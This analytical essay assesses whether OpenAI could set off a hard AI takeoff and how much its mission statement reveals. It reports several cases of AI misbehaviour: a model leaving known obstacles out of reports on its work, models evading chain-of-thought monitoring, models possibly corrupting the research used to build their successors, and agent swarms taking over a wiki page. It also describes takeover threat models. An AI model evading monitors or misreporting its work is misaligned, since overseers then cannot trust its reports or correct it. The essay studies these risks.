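After most human disasters, survivors can rebuild because the cause has gone away or weakened. An AI that had taken over would still be there, and might keep improving while people tried to recover. If it could stop them from ever regaining control, the loss would be existential even with eight billion people alive. But the loss might last only a few years if the AI broke down, stopped trying to keep control, or depended on people who could refuse to work.

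## Whether OpenAI or a similar company could set it off

Christiano's takeover scenario begins inside a single company. Whether OpenAI could be that company depends partly on what it means to cause a hard takeoff. OpenAI might be able to start one by itself. A takeoff might also happen if OpenAI continues its work but not if it stops. Or OpenAI might only hasten a takeoff that was coming anyway, because competition with it leads other companies to move faster and take fewer precautions.

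If a hard takeoff is possible, any of the companies developing advanced AI, including OpenAI, could cause one, and stopping one company may not prevent it. A company that pushes its competitors to build more powerful systems also adds to the danger, even if its own systems never take off.

### What a company would need

To run the whole loop itself, a company would need enough computing power, a record of its own research for AI to learn from, models that can do the research, and the willingness to let them do it.

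By Chan and colleagues' rough estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of researchers, if its models were good enough. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an account of its own research, OpenAI gave no total for its computing power and said only that it had grown significantly since 2025. The company added that a shortage of computing power may hold research back more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

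OpenAI also has records of its experiments, including failed ones, that outsiders can't see. A new company could buy the same chips, but it would not have those records. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets the code and logs from one of the failed experiments and has to find out what went wrong.

OpenAI's willingness is harder to judge. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, puts an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, reportedly said that self-improvement is its top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. This claim is second-hand. It comes from a social media post about a podcast, and Noah Smith reprinted the post above Naam's essay. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release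 a model.

### How much of OpenAI's research AI does

The main doubt is about what the models can do. In October 2025 Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI now says, based on its own measurements, that it has met the first target. By "research intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

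Fortune (2026) describes the system planned for March 2028 as able to set its own research questions. The first target, an intern-level system, would still need someone to choose its assignments, so meeting that target would be only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday here is eight hours, so for each day that a person works, agents run for about

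3.1 × 8 ≈ 25 hours.

That is roughly one agent per person, running day and night. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

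Some researchers use agents far more than others. The median researcher uses over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile uses over $7,000 worth. Researchers who ran experiments in August ran more per person than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. They had more computing power by then, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

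OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code, and since then the agents have taken on much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning is still a tiny part of the agents' output.

People also step in often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Suppose exactly half do, and a project consists of ten such tasks in a row. If the need for help on one task is unrelated to the need on the next, the chance that agents finish the project without any help is

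0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%,

even if every task eventually succeeds. An intervention might take only a minute, though. The figure is therefore good evidence that agents can't yet run a project alone, but poor evidence about how much time they save.

OpenAI says the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Naam reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as nearly flat and takes the data as a sign that the loop is weak. Both descriptions could be fair if the gains were small.

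Even a flat line would be hard to interpret. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them, and as agents improve, researchers may give them messier tasks of the same length. The success rate could then stay level while the agents got better. But OpenAI used an AI to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the true rates could be lower than the chart suggests. The data end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

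On this evidence, OpenAI alone could not have started a hard takeoff in the summer of 2026, because its agents still depended on people for direction. That could change quickly if a later model learned to plan research, since OpenAI already has the computers to run many copies of it.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for tracking AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 edition sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several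 months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

The Critical threshold is close to what a hard takeoff would need. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make a year's progress in about ten weeks. The High threshold is much easier to meet, because a good assistant can speed people up without replacing them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. A system card is the safety document a company publishes with a model. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the passage in which OpenAI rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High.

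OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has released outside the company, so an unreleased model may have reached the level earlier. The level's definition may also have changed since 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August.

OpenAI used five tests for self-improvement. A model had to diagnose failed experiments, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build a model from the data of a machine-learning competition. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the small language model a huge jump. He thinks the tests are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model, but not by themselves.

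All five tests start from a definite problem, so the model never has to decide which problem is worth solving. In the summer, OpenAI's agents also did less planning than any other kind of work. The High rating is therefore good evidence that Astra is a useful research assistant, but it doesn't show that Astra could direct the research.

Astra 6.2 also has weaknesses as an assistant. OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. A company that gave its research to a model like this would have to check the results carefully, which would use up some of the time saved.

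OpenAI also warns that a model could corrupt the research used to build its successors, and that the faulty work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm.

### Pursuing self-improvement while urging caution

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the day the company announced its research intern. He writes that internal results, which he does not publish, give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He says OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. The company could make its models better at mathematics, he says, but self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent.

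In the same essay he says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors a model mainly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions.

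Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The company has moved closer to automated research while one of its main ways of supervising that research has weakened.

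Pachocki does not think that greatly speeding up AI research is the right choice for researchers as a whole, at least in the short term. But he thinks the current path leads there, and that a company has to be at the frontier to influence what happens. Every leading company can make this argument, though, and if they all do, each will go faster than it thinks wise because it expects the others not to slow down.

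He sees this problem, and wants governments or other outside bodies to enforce safety standards that apply widely. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist. His strongest reason for continuing to build smarter models quickly is that people may need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. That is a better reason to have capable models than to let them build their successors before anyone can monitor them well.

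### Whether OpenAI could stop itself

OpenAI has slowed down several times since the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

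The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power going to reinforcement learning, whereas a further restriction in August mostly shifted computing power from Astra-class models to others. From 7 August, OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply the following split, if the total before the restriction is set at 100.

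| Reinforcement learning on | Before | A week later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Astra-class models | about 25 | about 10 |
| Other models | about 75 | about 87 |
| Total | 100 | about 98 |

Researchers had mostly found other uses for the machines. The restriction may still have made OpenAI safer, because it reduced work on the most dangerous model. But experiments on smaller models can also lead to better methods, so restricting one model slows research less than the drop in that model's computing power suggests.

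In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

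These decisions are evidence that OpenAI will give up something for safety. But none of them lasted long, and holding back a release would do little to slow a hard takeoff, because the loop runs inside the company, where staff can use a model that customers never see. To stop the loop, OpenAI would have to stop training its strongest models, or stop using them for research, for as long as the danger lasted.

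OpenAI has also added permanent controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models in training should have no live internet access and that OpenAI monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks. According to Constantin, the new monitoring in August required about 20% more computing power. OpenAI would save money by dropping the monitoring, so its willingness to keep paying for it is some evidence of commitment.

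Outsiders can't always tell whether such controls work. Fortune reports that evidence emerged in early September of another swarm of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano was due to join. The committee oversees the company's decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. This gives the committee substantial power over products, but OpenAI could still use an unreleased model in its own research unless someone stopped that too.

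A board's formal powers also work only if people obey it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A board that tried to stop the company's most important research might face the same resistance, particularly if rivals were offering the staff jobs.

### Whether stopping OpenAI alone would matter

OpenAI is not clearly ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 leads at its most expensive setting, and the leading models are tied one setting lower. METR's study suggests that Anthropic's research has already sped up considerably. Google also does not depend on OpenAI, since it trains its own frontier models and designs its own chips.

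Invented numbers show how much difference one company might make. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a 30% chance of starting a hard takeoff over some period, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Without OpenAI it is

1 − 0.7² = 51%.

If each company's chance of starting a hard takeoff were independent of the others', stopping OpenAI would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, half of its own 30%. The chances are probably linked, because the companies use similar methods and face the same diminishing returns. Several companies may be able to start a hard takeoff if those methods make one possible, and none can if they don't. If the chances are linked in this way, stopping OpenAI would change the date of a takeoff more than its probability.

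Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by about four months. If every closed developer stopped, open models might match today's best models by the spring of 2027. Their progress might also slow, because some open developers use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and they would have no new frontier models to learn from. Many would also lack the computing power to run millions of AI researchers, even if they had a good enough model.

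If OpenAI stopped, rival companies could buy the machines and hire the people it no longer needed. OpenAI's own researchers made a similar shift after the August restriction, moving their computing power to other models within a week. To prevent a takeoff, someone would have to limit the total chips and staff across all companies, or get the other leading companies to stop as well.

Stopping OpenAI could still matter if it got well ahead of its rivals. If it were four months from starting a takeoff and its nearest rival were eight months away, a halt would give people four extra months, which could be valuable if they used them to improve monitoring or agree on rules. Stopping OpenAI would also matter more if it were less careful than whoever came next.

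There is better evidence that OpenAI and its rivals speed up one another's work. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include people from Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They say that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Pachocki cites the same pressure as OpenAI's reason for pursuing self-improvement. Company leaders have an interest in blaming competition for choices they might have made anyway, but these rivals describe the pressure in the same terms and ask for limits on themselves.

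Companies can show restraint despite competition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Six weeks would use up about a third of a four-month lead, so a company with that lead could make only a few such delays before a rival caught up.

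A shared standard would reduce that cost. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

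## What OpenAI's mission says and how people read it

Outsiders know little about OpenAI's unreleased models, so some people judge where the company is heading by its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The mission specifies no date or method and doesn't commit OpenAI to building AGI itself. People often confuse it with the forecasts, plans and safety promises about AGI that OpenAI has also published.

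### The wording since 2015

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way would most help humanity, without needing to make money. The founders did not use the term AGI, but they thought AI might eventually match people at almost every intellectual task. They found it hard to predict when, because the field had surprised people before. Early researchers, for example, had hoped that a machine good at chess would show them how to build human-level intelligence, but it did not. In 2015, AI could recognise objects in pictures, transcribe speech and translate text.

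A decade later, OpenAI (2025) described its founding as a response to the potential of AGI in a letter to California's attorney general. That is roughly fair, since the founders wrote about human-level AI, but OpenAI adopted the term "AGI" later.

OpenAI stated its mission in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI called the timeline uncertain. It said it would "attempt to directly build" AGI, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. In written testimony to Congress that month, Clark (2018), who worked for OpenAI at the time, cited its Dota 2 project as a demonstration of powerful AI. The project had produced systems that could beat human champions at a complex video game, a much narrower ability than the Charter's definition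 of AGI requires.

In 2023 OpenAI began describing AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". AI could meet this definition and the Charter's at different times. An AI that reasons better than people but needs someone to check each step might be generally smarter without being highly autonomous. An AI that can't do physical work might also fall short of the Charter's definition, depending on how much valuable work is physical. Neither definition requires superintelligence or any particular speed of takeoff.

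OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, when, as Patel recalls, models still couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By April 2024 OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* had replaced the Charter's "attempt" with "We are building safe and beneficial AGI". The new wording is more confident, but building AGI doesn't mean OpenAI will finish it.

| Year | OpenAI's wording | What its systems could do |
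|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Advance digital intelligence" | None yet |
| 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (Charter) | Beat champions at a video game |
| 2020 | "Advance digital intelligence" (tax return) | Write coherent paragraphs |
| 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" (tax return) | Converse and write far better than before, with basic errors in arithmetic |
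| 2025 | The Charter's sentence (restructuring and tax return) | Beat the best humans in some intellectual competitions |
| 2026 | The Charter's sentence (Altman's principles) | Do some research tasks that take a person days |

The wording of OpenAI's mission did not change in step with its technology. The company used the same mission statement in 2018, when its best-known system played a video game, and in 2026, when its agents were doing research. For several years it also used two different statements at once, one in its Charter and one on its tax returns.

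### The missing "safely"

One of these changes, the removal of the word "safely", made news in early 2026. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, the management professor Ebrahim writes that he noticed the word was missing from OpenAI's tax return for 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return had contained it. American charities have to describe their mission on their tax return each year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption.

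In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's tax returns from 2016 to 2024 and found that OpenAI added "safely" to its mission in 2022, kept it in 2023 and dropped it in 2024. The word is also missing from the mission line in OpenAI's 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

Fortune was more accurate about safety in general. From 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", and from 2021 that it would develop such technology itself. The mission statement for 2024 is the first that doesn't mention safety.

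But that line is the Charter's sentence, which never contained "safely". OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" further down the same form. Altman signed the form on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the company's restructuring, and OpenAI may just have been making its documents match. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The edit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, and it is not evidence of how close the company is to AGI.

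OpenAI has also dropped "safely" from its launch announcement. The version reprinted on the day of the launch in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) called for AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website is still dated 11 December 2015, but the sentence ends at "as possible".

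### The mission after the restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated purpose as well as profit. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company has the same mission as the non-profit that controls it. It must publish the Charter and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. In decisions about safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

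These terms give the mission some legal force, so a court could rule that the directors had neglected it. But the terms concern how OpenAI should behave, not whether it can build AGI.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the non-profit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". He went further than the mission by assuming that AGI will arrive. Six months later, Altman (2026) repeated the mission in *Our principles* but used the term AGI only twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift in attention from the future to the present. But OpenAI was by then closer than ever to automating research, so how often it mentions AGI is a poor guide to what it can build.

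### Forecasts, plans and promises

OpenAI has published a mission, forecasts, plans and safety commitments, and different events would count against each. The mission is the company's purpose, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, a plan is what the company intends to do, and a safety commitment is a promise to act, or not to act, under certain conditions.

| Statement | Example from OpenAI | What would count against it |
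|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity | OpenAI works against that purpose |
| Forecast | AI will make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond | The discoveries don't come |
| Plan | Attempt to build AGI directly | OpenAI stops trying |
| Safety commitment | Help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first | OpenAI keeps competing with it |

In its 2023 post "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI said it preferred a gradual transition to AGI, because people and institutions would have time to adapt and "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". It planned to release weaker systems first and learn from how people used them. It also thought developers might have to agree to slow down at critical moments.

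OpenAI thought an AGI that could speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected the final stages of the transition to be fast, even if the early ones were slow. It also warned that progress could stall. A reader could accurately quote this post as evidence that OpenAI wanted a slow takeoff, expected a fast finish, or wasn't sure of reaching AGI at all.

OpenAI added that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but said it would act as if they were existential. The statement described how OpenAI would treat the risks without estimating how likely a catastrophe was.

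In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, the forecast for 2026 was much too cautious.

In the same post, OpenAI judged that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". OpenAI did not explain what it was measuring, so this is an impression, and the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%. OpenAI makes a more direct forecast about takeoff in *Built for broad benefit*, where it expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

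In the November post, OpenAI also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets close to recursive self-improvement. It wrote that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. But it set no test for when control was good enough and did not promise to slow down on its own.

The Charter is more specific about rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. If a rival met these conditions, OpenAI could carry out its mission by giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

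In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, argues that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits humanity, which is different from building it. The group says the mission might require OpenAI not to compete under some circumstances. It also points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

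### Taking OpenAI at its word

The Next Web's article on OpenAI's new Charter, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), concluded that "OpenAI is all-in on AGI". The article blurred the difference between developing AGI and making sure it benefits people, but it was right about OpenAI's direction.

The best argument for believing the company is that its behaviour has matched its words for years. In the Charter OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI and expected to need substantial resources. It then got both. Its first backers committed $1 billion in 2015. Ten years later, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of

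$130 billion / 0.26 = $500 billion.

Altman admits that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird". He explains that he believes AI can make everyone prosperous, and that this requires building far more computers. Someone who took the Charter literally in 2018 would have predicted much of this spending, while someone who dismissed it as publicity would probably have expected a more ordinary software company.

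The mission also seems to have affected some decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain also points to signs of weak oversight. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about these earlier problems.

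All this is good evidence that OpenAI is sincerely trying to build AGI, but weaker evidence that it will succeed. The researchers who worked on chess were also sincere, and their work didn't produce AGI. Investors may value OpenAI at $500 billion because they expect ChatGPT to be profitable, and they can be wrong about the technology.

### Discounting the mission

Willison and Ebrahim both treat the mission as something OpenAI adjusts to suit its business. Willison noted that the 2024 tax return dropped both "safely" and the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return, and wrote, "I guess they can finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns!" Ebrahim says more soberly that the new wording coincided with OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profits.

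A sceptic can go further and argue that the mission helps OpenAI whether or not it can build AGI, because an ambitious goal can attract good engineers long before anyone knows how to achieve it. In 2015 the founders hoped their goal and non-profit structure were "what matters most to the best in the field". OpenAI had no products then, so its purpose was one of the few things it could offer that a richer company couldn't. It now says its new structure lets it raise capital and attract the talent it needs for the mission.

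The evidence about investors is more mixed. In a California filing for 2020, OpenAI quoted a warning to investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since the company had no duty to make profits for them. That warning would put off many investors, though it might appeal to people who believed strongly in AGI. OpenAI no longer offers those terms, and its investors now hold ordinary stock.

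The sceptic's best point is that the mission would read the same if OpenAI were failing. If its progress had stopped in 2019, OpenAI could still have published the Charter's sentence every year, because the sentence has no date and no delay would have made it false. OpenAI might eventually have lost its staff and money and chosen a new purpose, but its weak models would have shown the failure before then.

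### Aim, ability and date

People who believe OpenAI's mission and people who discount it are often answering different questions. Believers usually mean that OpenAI wants AGI and is working towards it, and sceptics may agree but deny that wanting AGI shows an ability to build it. When Ebrahim and Willison discuss the tax returns, they are asking whether OpenAI puts safety or profit first, which is a question about its aims. They could be right about those aims without knowing how far away AGI is.

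OpenAI has described its aim in different ways. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's website has said that the company is building AGI. These statements are compatible if OpenAI thinks building AGI is the best way to make sure AGI goes well, but they would lead to different choices if a careful rival built it first.

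Evidence of OpenAI's ability has to come from sources other than its mission, such as tests of its models and records of its agents' research. OpenAI's forecasts are a better source for dates than its mission because people can check them afterwards. Its target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is much more relevant to a hard takeoff than the mission, which does not mention self-improvement.

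## How much weight a mission statement deserves

A company that wants AGI is more likely to build it than one that doesn't, so an AGI mission is some evidence that a company will succeed. Nobody has good enough data to measure how strong that evidence is, but a short calculation with invented numbers shows what different strengths would imply.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a given company will be the first to build AGI, and the evidence is that it has an AGI mission:

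likelihood ratio = P(AGI mission | first to AGI) / P(AGI mission | not first)

Suppose that before reading the mission, someone gives the company a 5% chance of being first. That is odds of 1 to 19. If such a mission is twice as likely for a company that will be first as for one that won't, the odds become 2 to 19, and the probability is

2 / (2 + 19) ≈ 9.5%.

Evidence that was ten times as likely would raise it much further:

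10 / (10 + 19) ≈ 34%.

The ratio is low whenever companies that fail would publish the same thing. *Sex, Lies & Mission Statements* cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which nine out of ten firms had used a mission statement. If 90% of companies have one, the ratio for having any mission statement can't be much above 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 5.5%. Missions that mention AGI are rarer, so they could be more informative.

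It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose a company has an AGI mission, its chief executive gives speeches about AGI, and its job adverts, blog and investor presentations all mention it. If these five pieces of evidence were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2⁵ = 32, which would raise the probability from 5% to 63%. But all five probably come from the same few leaders, who believe in AGI or want others to think they do. In that case the last four add almost nothing, and the probability rises only to about 9.5%.

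### When better evidence is available

A mission can look informative just because companies with AGI missions tend to have other advantages. In an invented example, 20 companies are trying to build advanced AI. Five are strong, meaning they have a lot of computing power and their models do well on tests.

| | Companies | With an AGI mission | Chance that each is first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 5 | 4 | 17% |
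| Weak | 15 | 3 | 1% |

The average chance is 5%. Someone who knows only that a company has an AGI mission should put its chance at

(4 × 17% + 3 × 1%) / 7 ≈ 10%,

which is about double the average, as in the first calculation. But once that person learns that the company is strong, the chance is 17% whether it has an AGI mission or not. If the company is weak, the chance is 1% either way. The mission was useful only as a clue to strength.

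OpenAI is clearly one of the strong companies. Its mission statement, a sentence from 2018, is very poor evidence about things outsiders can't see, such as how good its unreleased models are.

### How many organisations have pursued AGI

A more realistic starting probability would come from counting how many organisations have tried to build AGI and how many of them made progress. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) aimed to cover every active project and identified 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since the 2020 survey also concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017.

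Only two of the 72 projects (about 3%) are clearly frontier laboratories today, OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). A more generous count would add the projects at Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, because those companies now train their own large models. That makes six, or about 8%, although some of the listed projects may have contributed little to their companies' current models.

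Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. They suggest that some may have used the term to attract attention. If all 39 count as organisations with an AGI mission, the share that became frontier laboratories falls to about 2% on the strict count and 5% on the generous one.

The 2020 survey also allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for a mission like OpenAI's. Of the 72 projects, 38 said they wanted to benefit humanity, including both OpenAI and DeepMind. That leaves 36 of the other 70, so the ratio for becoming a frontier laboratory is

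1 / (36/70) ≈ 1.9.

Size was a much better guide. The survey rated four projects as large, which meant roughly 50 or more full-time staff. They were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The same calculation for size gives

1 / (2/70) = 35.

Both ratios rest on only two successes, so they could be far off. OpenAI and DeepMind were already among the leaders in 2020, so the ratios partly measure who kept an existing lead. Still, the error would have to be large for the stated goal to be as informative as the size.

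The researchers also treat the count of 72 projects as a minimum, because they searched only public information, mostly in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later. Any projects they missed were probably small, in which case the true success rate is lower. But 30 of the 72 had about five staff or fewer, so an average across the whole list is too low for a company of OpenAI's size.

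The list also leaves out organisations that reached the frontier without having an AGI project in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Google Brain because it worked mainly on narrow AI, although several inventors of the transformer had worked there. They found no AGI project at Alibaba, which now trains some of the best-known open models. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and it describes its mission as being about "transformative AI", not AGI. An AGI mission was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for reaching the frontier.

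Finally, the survey can show how often organisations that aim to build AGI became leaders in AI, but not how often such leaders go on to build it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when people should believe a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such "cheap talk" in 1982. In their model, one side knows something and sends a message that the other side can't check before deciding what to do. How much the message can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests differ.

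Suppose a company's progress towards AGI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. Investors want to invest an amount equal to it, while the company wants them to invest 0.1 more. The company can't credibly report the exact number, because investors know it would exaggerate. The most it can credibly tell them is whether the number is above or below 0.3.

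The boundary falls at 0.3 because a company at that level of progress has no reason to prefer either message. It wants an investment of 0.4. Investors assume progress of 0.15, the middle of the lower range, if they get the low message, and 0.65 if they get the high one. Both are 0.25 away from what the company wants. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more than its progress justified, investors could learn nothing from its messages.

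A company that wants as much money as possible has a reason to claim progress, however little it has made. In January 2025 Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, quotes this and advises caution about such claims, because big companies gain from hype around their products. She adds that Hinton and Bengio also thought superintelligence might be as little as five years away. Because they worked outside those companies, their agreement is stronger evidence than another company statement would be.

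Real companies also have reputations to protect, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. Altman's claim could embarrass OpenAI if its progress stopped. The mission carries less of this risk because it gives no date.

Michael Spence used education in 1973 to show how a difficult act can be more convincing than a statement. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. The effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.6 for an able worker and 1.5 for anyone else. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, an able worker gains 0.4 overall by getting a degree, while any other worker would lose 0.5. Only able workers get degrees, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if they learned nothing useful.

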